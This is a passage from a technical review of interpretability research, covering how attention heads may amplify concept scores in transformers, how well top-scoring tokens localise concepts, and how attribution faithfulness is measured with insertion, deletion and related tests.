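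The head also amplifies high scores whether they are true or false. In an input with nine tokens at 0 and one stray token at 1, the gap grows by 2.7%, compared with 16.7% for the gap between the top token and the low ones in the first example. Small false spikes therefore grow more slowly than large true ones, but a false spike that starts as high as a true one, in similar surroundings, grows just as fast. The theorems can explain why high scores become extreme, but extreme scores are reliable only if the high scores were mostly right to begin with.

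### Attention narrows and the scores even out

As the gaps widen, attention concentrates on the two most extreme tokens. Tokens with positive scores give more and more of their weight to the highest-scoring token, and tokens with negative scores give it to the lowest. For token i in an input of N tokens, the share of attention that goes to all the other tokens is at most

(N − 2) exp(−γ|s_i|δ)

where δ is the margin between the extreme on token i's side of zero and its nearest rival. The limit is uninformative at first. For the top token in the example it is 8e⁻¹ = 2.9, and a share can't exceed 1 anyway. It tightens quickly as the scores and margins grow.

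Once the top token has nearly all the attention, every token with a positive score receives the same addition, λ times the top score s_A. The top score becomes (1 + λ)s_A and any other positive score becomes s_i + λs_A. The shortfall of the lower score, as a fraction of the top one, is then

1 − s_i′/s_A′ = (1 − s_i/s_A) / (1 + λ)

The absolute gap stays the same as the scores grow, so the relative gap shrinks, by a third at every layer when λ = 0.5. Goldberg and colleagues call this equalisation.

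The next table applies the same head to the ten tokens three more times.

| Step | Eight low tokens | Middle token | Top token | Growth of lower gap | Growth of upper gap | Middle ÷ top | Top token's attention to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | | | 0.50 | |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 2.48 | 13.6% | 19.7% | 0.52 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.80 | 3.33 | 21.6% | 28.1% | 0.54 | 60% |
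| 3 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 4.87 | 41.1% | 28.4% | 0.60 | 88% |
| 4 | 2.32 | 5.24 | 7.30 | 49.6% | 4.7% | 0.72 | 99% |

The upper gap grows faster for only two steps. By the third, the top token gets so much of the attention that the other tokens form a tail below the weighted mean. The skew is then negative for high-scoring tokens, and the lower gap grows faster. After four steps, the tokens that started at 0 have reached 32% of the top score.

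In this model, a concept therefore concentrates in a few tokens only temporarily. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that real transformers end before equalisation takes over. That is plausible, since weaker heads would make the early phase last longer. But they don't estimate how many layers this phase should last in any of the models they study, so the theory fits either a tail that sharpens throughout the network or one that fades halfway through.

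The theorems also don't show that a maximum should detect concepts better than a mean. In the first step of the example, the maximum rises by 24% while the mean of all ten scores rises by 66%, from 0.30 to 0.50. Much of the rise in the mean doesn't help detection, because the same head would also raise a small positive mean by about half or more in an input without the concept. Whether the maximum or the mean gains more depends on the noise in inputs with and without the concept.

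### Why attention doesn't make all tokens alike

Earlier theoretical work on attention emphasises the opposite effect. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that a network made only of attention layers quickly makes all its tokens identical. Such a network has no skip connections and no multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the small networks that process each token separately after attention.

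The one-concept head shows how the two results fit together. Without the skip connection, the new scores in the example would be only the head's additions, 0.15, 0.286 and 0.483. The gaps would shrink from 1 to 0.136 and 0.197, because the factor 1 + λγV̄ becomes λγV̄. The variance of a set of scores can't exceed a quarter of their squared range R, so the new range is at most

λγR³ / 4

The range in the example falls from 2 to 0.33 in one layer and to less than 0.003 in the next. Dong and colleagues found the same cubic rate for whole embeddings. Their bound guarantees collapse when the tokens start out similar enough or the weights are small enough.

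In experiments on several standard architectures, Dong and colleagues found that skip connections were critical to preventing collapse, and that MLPs slowed it.

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) proved the result closest to Goldberg and colleagues' in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*. They kept the skip connections but left out MLPs, layer normalisation and multiple heads. They treated depth as continuous time and began with tokens that are single numbers, which makes their equation a continuous version of the score update above. They proved that at most three tokens, typically the highest and lowest, end up with the attention of all but at most one of the others. It was therefore already known that attention concentrates on the extremes. Goldberg and colleagues' contribution is to interpret the single number as a concept score and to link skew to the growth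 of the upper tail.

Geshkovski and colleagues showed that the behaviour of tokens with many dimensions depends on the value matrix, which determines what a head adds to each token. If this matrix stretches one direction more than any other, by a positive factor, and the head's attention also favours that direction, the tokens' rescaled coordinates along it settle at no more than three values. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) similarly finds that when the tokens of an idealised transformer converge, they do so along this leading direction.

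A matrix has only one leading direction, but a model represents many concepts. Goldberg and colleagues in effect assume a head whose leading direction is the concept. Different heads could handle different concepts, but a single head can't be devoted entirely to both "dog" and "wood". If "dog" is one of many directions that a head handles, we can't infer much about the scores for "dog" from results about the leading direction.

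The sign also matters. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that all tokens collapse to zero when the value matrix is the negative identity matrix. In the score update, a negative λ likewise gives a slope below 1, so a head that writes against the concept narrows the gaps between token scores as long as the slope stays positive. Whether a layer widens or narrows these gaps therefore depends on the sum of its heads, some of which may write against the concept.

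Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada (2025), in *Consensus Is All You Get*, proved under several sets of assumptions that all tokens converge to each other as depth increases. In that limit, no token would stand out. This agrees with equalisation in that enough attention of this kind eventually removes the contrast that tail detection needs.

In text models, tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), an overview of this literature, reports similar convergence results for such models. In one case, the first token stays fixed and all the others converge to it. The first token then influences the others because of its position, regardless of its concept score.

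Goldberg and colleagues' proofs assume that every token can attend to every other. Suppose instead that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and that three tokens score 1, 2 and 0.9, in that order, with λ = γ = 0.5 again. The first token attends only to itself and moves to 1.5. The third attends to all three and moves to 1.61. It now scores higher than the first, which the gap-amplification theorem rules out. Treating the restriction as noise doesn't fix the proof, because the theory allows only limited changes to the comparison, and blocking a token completely is an unlimited one. The theorems fit image encoders with unrestricted attention, such as CLIP's, better than they fit Llama or Qwen reading text.

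### Looking for such heads in real models

Any head can be described as a concept-aligned part plus a remainder, so the assumption has content only if the aligned part is positive and the remainder is small enough. Goldberg and colleagues tested whether the aligned part is positive. For each concept, they fitted one direction to the embeddings entering an attention layer and another to the embeddings after the layer's update. They then calculated two numbers for each head:

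γ̂ = q(c_in) · k(c_in) / √d_h

λ̂ = c_out · (W_O W_V c_in)

Here c_in and c_out are the two concept directions, q and k are the head's query and key maps, d_h is the head's dimension, and W_V and W_O are the matrices that determine what the head adds. A positive γ̂ means tokens with high scores give each other more attention. A positive λ̂ means the head writes the concept back with the same sign.

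Some heads might give positive values for almost any direction, so the researchers compared each head's results with those for 5,000 random directions that had a similar statistical structure to the embeddings. At each depth, they selected the head whose weaker result of the two stood out most from the random ones. The best of many heads will often stand out by chance, so they repeated the selection for every random direction. They also corrected for the number of concepts and depths tested.

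Every concept had at least one aligned head in every model tested, with a median of six per concept and a maximum of nine. These figures appear to count depths rather than heads, because the test uses only the best head at each sampled depth, so several aligned heads at one depth would count once. The maximum also matches the nine depths the researchers sampled in Llama for images.

Aligned heads are most common in early and middle layers, where the in-concept and out-of-concept scores also separate fastest. This fits the theory, although other processes at those depths could produce the same match. The evidence is weaker for DebugML's assumption that each layer has at least one aligned head, because such heads become less frequent towards the end of the network and text models have somewhat fewer than vision models.

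The test also doesn't measure how much of a head's behaviour the concept explains. A head can be more aligned with "dog" than nearly all random directions and still base most of its attention on something else, such as position or colour. The theorems require the concept's contribution to outweigh everything else the head responds to, which is a much stronger condition than statistical significance.

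### Removing the heads

Goldberg and colleagues next removed aligned heads to see whether the tail shrank. They used GoEmotions and COCO, a set of everyday photographs with outlined objects, and worked at the depth where each model had the most aligned heads. They defined the tail as the top 5% of positions by concept score before the attention layer, and the bulk as those between the 40th and 60th percentiles. They removed heads one after another, from most to least aligned, and measured how far the gap between the average tail and bulk scores fell after the layer's update. For comparison, they also removed heads in 64 random orders.

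Removing the aligned heads first reduced the difference more than removing random heads did in 80 of 83 concept-model pairs. The pairs are 29 COCO concepts in both CLIP and Llama, 14 emotions in Llama, and 11 of those emotions in Qwen. The three exceptions are "appliance", "electronic" and "TV" in CLIP, and all three gave the expected result in Llama.

This is good evidence that the alignment measure identifies heads that matter for the tail at that layer. But the result is partly expected, because the heads were selected for writing the concept back into the embeddings, and the outcome is how much of the concept is in the embeddings afterwards. A head with a positive λ in which every token attends mostly to itself would also widen the gap, even if the concept didn't direct its attention. Testing whether attention guided by the concept matters, as the theory requires, would take a comparison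 with heads that write the concept equally strongly but have a low γ̂, rather than with random heads.

The 83 results are also not fully independent. Related concepts such as "car", "truck" and "vehicle" may depend on the same heads, and the three related exceptions show that such concepts can fail together.

### Simulated heads and noise

To isolate the predicted dynamics, Goldberg and colleagues built artificial heads that read and write one direction in a 16-dimensional space. They passed 200 artificial tokens through the same head 100 times and repeated this from 100 random starts. With larger values of γ and λ, attention concentrated on the extremes sooner and gaps grew faster, until equalisation became dominant.

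This confirms that the algebra describes what such a head does when it processes whole embeddings. It is weak evidence about trained models, because the researchers chose starting scores that suit the theory. Each token starts at 0.5 plus a draw from a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail and a standardised skewness of about 2.9. No token starts near 0, although most background tokens in real inputs have scores near 0.

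The researchers also added noise, holding γ and λ at 0.1. Attention took longer to concentrate when there were errors in the comparisons that direct it, and equalisation took longer when there were errors in what the head writes. Together, the two kinds of error slowed the growth of the gaps and sometimes reversed it for a time. The researchers designed these errors to do as much damage as possible within set limits, so ordinary interference of the same size should do less.

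The theory has a matching result for limited noise. If no comparison is off by more than Ξ and no score is off by more than ℰ, the new gap differs from (1 + λγV̄) times the old one by at most

½λ(e^{4Ξ} − 1)R + 2ℰ

where R is again the range of the scores and V̄ now uses the noisy attention. In the ten-token example, the comparisons γ s_i s_j run from 0 to 2. An error of only 0.1 in each, with no other noise, gives a limit of ½ × 0.5 × 0.49 × 2 = 0.25. That is more than either gap grew in the first step, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the gaps grow at all. They often still would, since the limit is a worst case. But the guarantee is fragile, and the alignment tests don't measure how large Ξ and ℰ are in real heads.

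### From one head to a whole model

The theory follows one head at a time and puts everything else in the layer, including the other heads and the MLP, into ℰ. These other components may account for much of the concentration. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in an idealised transformer, MLPs can bring tokens arbitrarily close together, or into several clusters, whatever the attention matrices are. Trained MLPs may behave quite differently. But an MLP could just as well detect the concept in a single token and sharply raise that token's score, which would create a tail without attention between tokens. Removing MLPs as well as heads would show how much each contributes.

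The theory also keeps the concept direction fixed across layers, whereas Goldberg and colleagues fit a new concept vector at each layer when they measure the distributions. Some of the growing separation could arise because the vectors fitted at later layers match the labels better, even if no token's score along the earlier direction has grown. Measuring scores along one fixed direction at every layer would help to separate these explanations, but a concept whose direction gradually rotates would then appear to fade. Tokens that attract attention regardless of their content could also produce extreme scores.

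None of the head experiments measures detection. The removal test stops right after the attention layer, and its tail consists of the highest-scoring positions, whether or not annotators would label them with the concept. A smaller gap there need not make a detector worse, because later layers might restore the gap, or scores might fall equally on inputs with and without the concept. To test whether the heads affect detection, researchers would have to remove them, run the rest of the network and recalculate F1 on labelled inputs with a newly tuned threshold, both for the highest-scoring tokens and for the mean. If both rules got worse by the same amount, the aligned heads would be carrying the concept in general, and would not explain why a few tokens should be the best place to look for it.

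## Can the highest-scoring tokens show where a concept begins and ends?

The highest-scoring tokens can mark a place where a concept is, but they usually cover too little of it to show its extent. A researcher can detect a dog from a single patch with a reliably high score. Outlining the dog is much harder because all its patches, even those at its edges, have to score higher than the patches around the dog.

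### Pointing, outlining and leaving an image unmarked

Pointing means picking one token inside the concept. The usual measure is pointing accuracy, the share of inputs in which the highest-scoring token lies inside the region that annotators labelled. It needs no threshold, because it uses only the top token. The chance of a random guess succeeding equals the fraction of the image that the region covers, so a large region such as the sky is easier to point at than a small one such as a bird.

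Outlining means marking all of the concept's tokens and no others. It requires a cut-off that turns the scores into a yes or no for each token, and the result depends heavily on where the cut-off is. One common measure is F1 with tokens in place of inputs. Another is intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens that are both marked and labelled, divided by the number that are either. For a single outline, one determines the other:

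F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

They therefore rank outlines of the same image identically, but IoU gives lower numbers. An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

A good map should also leave an image unmarked when the concept is absent. F1 and IoU don't measure this if researchers compute them only on inputs that contain the concept. Goldberg and colleagues compare localisation targets only on inputs that contain the concept and have at least one SuperActivator, so their comparison doesn't penalise a map for false marks in concept-free inputs or for inputs where the detector missed the concept altogether.

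The table shows how these aims conflict, using an invented image in which a dog covers 40 of 256 patches. The last column assumes that background patches pass the cut-off as often in an image without a dog as they do in this one.

| Cut-off | Dog patches marked | Background patches marked | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Patches marked with no dog present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
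| Middle | 30 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 24 |
| Loose | 38 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 107 |
| None | 40 | 216 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 256 |

The strict cut-off marks no patches wrongly, but it finds only 20% of the dog, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2 = 0.33. Marking the whole image scores 0.27, not much lower, even though that map is useless. The middle cut-off gives the best outline, but it also marks 24 patches in an image with no dog.

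Some methods set the cut-off relative to each map, for example at half of its highest score. This helps when scores are lower in some images than in others, but it always marks something, since every map has a highest score. Heatmaps can have the same problem if the software rescales the colours for each image, because the strongest patch then looks bright red however weak its score. Goldberg and colleagues avoid this in their additional examples by using one colour scale for all of a concept's test inputs.

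A fixed, strict threshold is good at leaving an image unmarked when a concept is absent. In the photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, "animal" and "car" have SuperActivators, but no patch scores high enough to be one for "person". However, the threshold outlines concepts poorly. In the same photograph, many patches of the car score no higher than the background.

### How much of a concept the top tokens cover

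For each input, Goldberg and colleagues divided the number of SuperActivators by the number of in-concept tokens. They used linear separators on Llama, with the tail fraction that worked best for each concept. In every dataset, most inputs containing the concept have at most about one SuperActivator per five in-concept tokens.

That ratio limits how well SuperActivators can outline a concept. Even if all of them lay inside the concept, they would mark only one in five of its tokens, giving a recall of 20% and an F1 of 0.33. The actual scores may be lower, because the count covers the whole input, not just the labelled region.

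The ratio is low partly because of how the threshold was set. If every input has the same number of in-concept tokens and 10% of all in-concept tokens pass the threshold, at most half of the inputs can have 20% or more of theirs above it. If only 5% pass, the limit is a quarter. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept in only a few places. It mainly shows that a threshold chosen for detection leaves most in-concept tokens unmarked.

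Researchers could lower the threshold to outline a concept, but some background patches would then pass it too, because their scores overlap with the concept's. In the earlier OpenSurfaces example, a threshold at the 98th percentile of background scores marks 16 of an object's 40 patches and about 4 patches outside it, for an F1 of 0.53. Goldberg and colleagues report a best F1 of 0.35 for raw token scores on this dataset.

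Small surfaces could explain the shortfall, since the same calculation gives only 0.26 for a surface of three patches. The choice of background could also explain it, because the 98th percentile comes from images that lack the concept, whereas an outline has to separate a wooden table from the floor beside it. Goldberg and colleagues leave such floor patches out of their distributions, so the published histograms don't show the contrast an outline depends on.

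One way around the conflict is to use two thresholds, as John Canny did in his 1986 method for finding edges in images. Nothing is marked unless a patch passes the strict threshold. The mark then extends to connected patches that pass the looser one. In the invented example, the image without a dog would stay unmarked, while the marked area of the dog could grow from 8 patches towards 30. The gain depends on the concept's patches being connected and on the mark not spreading into the background.

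### A precedent from image networks

Researchers met a similar trade-off in convolutional networks, which preceded transformers as the standard design for image recognition. In 2016 Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced class activation mapping, which shows where an image classifier finds evidence for a class. The network computes a list of features at each position in the image, averages the features over all positions and applies a set of class weights to the average. Because the mean of the scores equals the score of the mean, the weights can be applied at each position instead:

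class score = (1/n) Σᵢ ⟨fᵢ, w⟩

where fᵢ is the list of features at position i and w is the set of class weights. The map of ⟨fᵢ, w⟩ is in effect a heatmap of token scores, with the class weights as the concept vector.

Zhou and colleagues argued that average pooling encourages a network to find the whole object, while max pooling encourages it to find only the most distinctive part. Under an average, raising the score at any position raises the class score by the same amount, so recognising a dog's legs as well as its face can help in training. Under a maximum, only the highest-scoring position affects the class score, so once the face scores high, recognising the legs as well adds nothing. In their experiments on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the two versions classified about equally well, but the one with average pooling located objects somewhat better.

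In 2020 Junsuk Choe and colleagues re-evaluated several methods that were supposed to improve on class activation mapping. They found that earlier studies had often tuned them with location labels that the methods were not supposed to need, and that the choice of cut-off had a large effect on the results. When they tuned every method the same way, the newer ones did no better overall than the original. The re-evaluation did not repeat the comparison of average and max pooling, so it neither supports nor refutes that result, but it does show that a small advantage in localisation may come from the cut-off.

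The argument about pooling concerns training, so it doesn't apply to the supervised vectors from Goldberg and colleagues, who count all the labelled patches of a dog, including its legs, as positive examples when fitting the vector. If the legs still score low, max pooling can't be the reason.

### Using the raw scores as a map

The simplest map uses every token's score, not just the highest. Hyesu Lim and colleagues made such maps in 2024 with a sparse autoencoder trained on the patches of CLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. Goldberg and colleagues used raw scores as a localisation baseline and measured F1 against the labelled regions.

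Their results show that a vector can be excellent for detection but mediocre for localisation. The next table compares linear separators with k-means vectors on Llama, using the maximum for detection and raw scores for localisation. CLEVR contains computer-generated images, each with one coloured shape, and Pascal contains photographs with outlined objects and parts.

| Dataset | Detection, linear separator | Detection, k-means | Localisation, linear separator | Localisation, k-means |
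|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

On CLEVR, k-means vectors and linear separators detect concepts equally well, but the F1 of the k-means maps is little more than half that of the linear separators. On Pascal, the difference is 0.02 in detection and 0.20 in localisation. The localisation gap nearly disappears on CLEVR with CLIP, where the k-means vectors reach 0.74 and the linear separators 0.76.

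The difference probably comes partly from how the researchers chose the vectors. They trained the linear separators on labelled patches, and the labels mark where the concept is. For k-means, they matched each concept to the vector that best detected it, regardless of where the high scores fell. The concept "dog" could therefore be matched to a vector that responds only to a dog's nose, or only to the grass beneath dogs.

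Goldberg and colleagues also used the top tokens as a template, averaging the embeddings of an image's SuperActivators and scoring every patch by its similarity to that average. This should improve the map if the top tokens represent the concept better than the global vector does. When the global vector was a linear separator, the template's map was worse for both models on all four image datasets. For Llama on COCO, the score fell from 0.65 to 0.50. One likely reason for the drop is that a patch's embedding represents much more than the concept. A template built from a brown dog's face also encodes brown fur and perhaps the lighting, so it can give low scores to the dog's white paws and high scores to a brown sofa. A linear separator has learned from many images which of these properties to ignore.

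### When a score describes something elsewhere in the image

A token's score may reflect something elsewhere in the image, because attention mixes information between patches. A heatmap places the score over the token's own patch, so it can show the wrong location for what the score reflects.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found clear exceptions in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on 1.4 million images and ranked the directions by their contribution to a linear classifier's predictions. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three was what they call an "Elsewhere" concept, which was active across much of the image but not on the animal. The activation disappeared when the researchers masked the animal, so it didn't depend on the background scenery alone.

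A direction of this kind could detect rabbits very well even though none of its highest-scoring tokens would be on the rabbit. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because the high scores are correct evidence that the image contains a rabbit. Inverting the map might help to locate the animal, but only if the researcher already knew that the direction was of this kind.

Fel and colleagues show that this happens, but their examples don't establish how common it is among the concept vectors used in practice. Vectors fitted to labelled patches should be less vulnerable than vectors chosen for their detection scores, because the positive examples used to fit them come from the object itself, where an "Elsewhere" direction is inactive. "Elsewhere" directions might account for some of the poor k-means maps, although clusters that cover only part of an object would also lower F1. Pointing accuracy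 would help distinguish the two, because a vector for part of a dog still activates most strongly on the dog.

The same study found directions that respond mainly to edges. The 50 directions that mattered most for segmentation, the task of assigning each part of an image to an object or region, were all active along contours and other boundaries. A map of one of these directions could trace a dog's outline closely and still get a low F1, because it leaves the interior unmarked. DINOv2 therefore represents where objects end, but a heatmap for "dog" alone may not include this information. Combining that heatmap with the edge directions could improve outlines, particularly for small objects, because more of their patches lie on the edge. In a square object of 4 by 4 patches, for example, 12 of the 16 do.

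In decoder-only text models, the first words of a passage may score low because they can't attend to the later words that reveal the concept. The words after the passage can attend back to it and may score high even though the concept has ended. A map of the raw scores would then tend to mark the concept as starting and ending too late. Labels that cover whole sentences add to the difficulty. For example, "Some people argue that" is enough to identify a counterclaim in an essay but doesn't indicate where it will end.

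### Smoothing the map

Noise in individual patches is easier to reduce than the displacement that attention causes. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) represent images through named concepts, each with its own heatmap. They trained a sparse autoencoder on individual patches from CLIP's final layer because concepts learned from a summary of the whole image were poorly tied to locations. With image-level scores, for example, "field" and "cow" can appear related just because cows often stand in fields.

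They considered the patch embeddings too noisy to use directly, even in a version designed to preserve location. Before training the autoencoder, they therefore blended each patch's embedding with those of patches that DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, represents similarly. A small added layer learned to predict which patches belonged together. The blend is an average that gives most weight to patches likely to show the same thing, so it can raise a leg patch's low "dog" score by more than it raises the grass's.

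Wittenmayer and colleagues report that their method localises concepts better than earlier methods on images with labelled objects and parts. The methods also differ in how they learn concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. Smoothing should work best when errors vary from patch to patch. If every patch of grass carries the information that there is a rabbit elsewhere in the image, averaging the grass patches produces a cleaner map that still marks the grass as rabbit.

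## How is the faithfulness of an attribution measured?

An attribution map can outline a dog perfectly and still be unfaithful, because the model may have used the lead to identify the dog. Researchers have no ground truth for what a model's computation depends on, so they test faithfulness indirectly, usually by altering the input according to the map and recording the effect on the model's output.

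### Faithfulness and plausibility

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Agreement with human labels, such as the F1 of a map against an object's outline, measures plausibility.

The difference between an attribution's faithfulness to the model and its agreement with human labels is clearest when the model makes a mistake. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, also detected a cow. Their map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. An annotator would not have marked a cow anywhere, so the map could not score well on agreement with the labels, although it probably identifies the cause of the error.

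Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human labels, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model. They also warn against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help people. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which predictions to trust, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached them.

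Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out, and the omission will matter for some input. They suggest measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, perhaps separately for each model, task or kind of input.

### Faithful to what?

An attribution map can be faithful only to the quantity it explains. For a classifier, this is usually the probability of the predicted class. For Goldberg and colleagues, it is the input's average similarity to a target at one layer. A map that is faithful to this similarity shows which tokens align the embeddings with "joy", but not whether later layers use "joy". For example, a model asked to name the present in a thank-you letter may represent the writer's joy but answer from the word "bicycle" alone. Deleting "wonderful" from the letter would then lower the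 alignment with joy without changing the answer.

The insertion and deletion tests of Goldberg and colleagues cover only the step from the patches to the concept. Connecting the concept to the answer takes a separate test. TCAV, for example, tests whether moving an embedding slightly along the concept vector would raise the model's score for a class. A researcher who claims that a model answered "zebra" because of the stripes in certain patches needs evidence for both steps.

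### Insertion and deletion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two scores that most later work uses, deletion and insertion. For deletion, the researcher removes tokens one at a time, starting with the one the map ranks highest, and runs the model after each removal to record the quantity. The score is the area under the curve of the quantity against the fraction of tokens removed. If the map ranks the tokens that matter highest, the quantity drops early and the area is small. For insertion, the researcher starts from a blank input and adds tokens in the same order, so a large area is better.

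In an invented example, the text is "What a wonderful gift" and the quantity being attributed is the text's alignment with "joy". One attribution map ranks the words as wonderful, gift, What, a, and another ranks them in reverse.

| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful first | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "A" first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each step covers a quarter of the text. Joining the points with straight lines gives the first map an area of

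0.25 × (1.0/2 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0/2) = 0.375

and the second an area of 0.65. The first map is better.

The table also contains the insertion scores. Adding "wonderful", then "gift", "What" and "a" to a blank text produces the inputs in the second row from right to left, with values of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The first map's insertion score is therefore 0.65, the same as the reversed map's deletion score. These two scores are always equal if removing a token leaves the same kind of blank that insertion starts from.

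Both scores use only the order in which a map ranks the tokens. A map that gives "wonderful" 99% of the credit scores the same as one that gives it 30% if both rank the tokens alike, so neither score measures whether the sizes of the attributions are right.

RISE, the attribution method in the same paper, covers an image with thousands of random masks and rates each pixel by the model's average confidence when that pixel is visible. The paper compares it with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on partly hidden inputs, and Grad-CAM, which weights the network's internal feature maps by their gradients. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, RISE had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM. It also had the best (highest) insertion score, 0.727, compared with 0.694 for LIME and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE has a natural advantage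 in these tests because they hide pixels, as it does to build its maps. Class activation mapping did better than RISE on pointing accuracy, which relies on human labels. With the same network on COCO photographs, its highest point fell on the object 58.4% of the time, compared with 55.6% for RISE.

### Areas on different scales

An area depends on both the ranking and the size of the recorded values. The next table keeps the order from "wonderful" to "a" and changes only the recorded quantity.

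| Recorded quantity | Full text | Blank text | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1.0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.65 |
| Halved | 0.5 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.325 |
| Reduced by 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.175 | 0.45 |

Halving the quantity halves both areas, which improves the map's deletion score and worsens its insertion score. The third quantity scores better than the second on both, even though the token ranking is identical. Better scores on both therefore show that one map ranks tokens better than another only if the two maps explain the same quantity.

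When several methods explain the probability of the same class, their curves start and end at the same values and this problem doesn't arise. It does arise when the target changes. Goldberg and colleagues compare maps for the global concept vector with maps for a local target, and an input's similarity to one target can cover a very different range from its similarity to the other. A simple correction rescales each curve by its own endpoints:

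(value − blank value) / (full value − blank value)

All three rows of the table then give 0.375 and 0.65. The correction divides by the difference between the values for the full and blank inputs, so it becomes unstable when those values are nearly the same. A researcher could also record the same quantity for both maps, such as the probability of the model's answer, and use the maps only to set the order of deletion.

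When similarity is averaged over tokens and the researcher cuts tokens out instead of replacing them with blanks, the area under the insertion curve depends partly on how many unrelated tokens the input has. For example, if four tokens have similarities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the target, and we ignore attention between them, the average is 0.8 for the first token alone but 0.3 for the whole input. The insertion curve therefore starts high and falls as more tokens are added.

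### Removing or keeping a few words

Work on text often uses two simpler measures. *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each answer, defines them for a selected set of words r in a text x. If m is the model's probability for the answer it originally gave, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness means the model's prediction depended on the selected words, and low sufficiency means those words alone were nearly enough to produce it. If the values for "What a wonderful gift" were probabilities, selecting "wonderful" and "gift" would give a comprehensiveness of 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and a sufficiency of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2.

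The evaluator must choose how many words to select. *ERASER* (2019) uses the average length of the passages that people marked in each dataset, so human labels influence a measure meant to work without them. It also offers a version that averages over several cut-offs, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens.

The benchmark's results show that an attribution can be plausible without being faithful. On articles about clinical trials, the attention weights of a small text model identified the words that people had marked far better than random scores did. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.506 for attention and 0.014 for random scores. But removing the words with the most attention barely affected the model's predictions. Comprehensiveness was −0.002 for those words and −0.001 for random words. On film reviews, attention again agreed best with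 people, but LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Low comprehensiveness doesn't prove that a map is wrong, though, because texts often contain redundant evidence. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) selected the top 10% of tokens in film reviews. The model's confidence in its answer averaged 85.8% with only those tokens and 77.7% with only the others, so either part of the review was enough. A model may rely on "wonderful" in the first line and still give the same answer without it because the last line contains "superb".

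### Masked inputs are unlike training data

A photograph with grey holes, or a review reduced to every tenth word, is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output may change because the input is unusual rather than because important information is missing.

The filling can itself add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval patch of image on a plain background for a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which avoids sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred region contained. Since the fillings differ, insertion does not produce the same images as deletion in reverse order.

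Hsia and colleagues showed how much of a score can come from behaviour on masked inputs. They trained a detector to recognise whether a text was whole, contained only the selected words, or had those words removed. Whole texts went to the original model. The system assigned full confidence to the answer when given only the selected words, and none when they were removed. Predictions on whole reviews stayed the same, with an F1 of 92.4%, and so did the explanations. But the comprehensiveness of attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly selected words scored 0.65, while the best score without the detector was LIME's 0.38.

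This means that two models can give the same outputs on every normal input and still get completely different faithfulness scores. It isn't evidence that published scores are inflated, because an ordinary model has no such detector.

One of several proposed remedies is ROAR (remove and retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trains a new model on the altered training images and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model has trained on images with missing pixels, the gaps in the test images are normal for it. Several popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings in this test. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. If the original recognised dogs by their faces, the new one can learn to use their collars, and its accuracy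 may hardly fall even though the map correctly highlighted the faces. Retraining is also unrealistic for a model as large as Llama.

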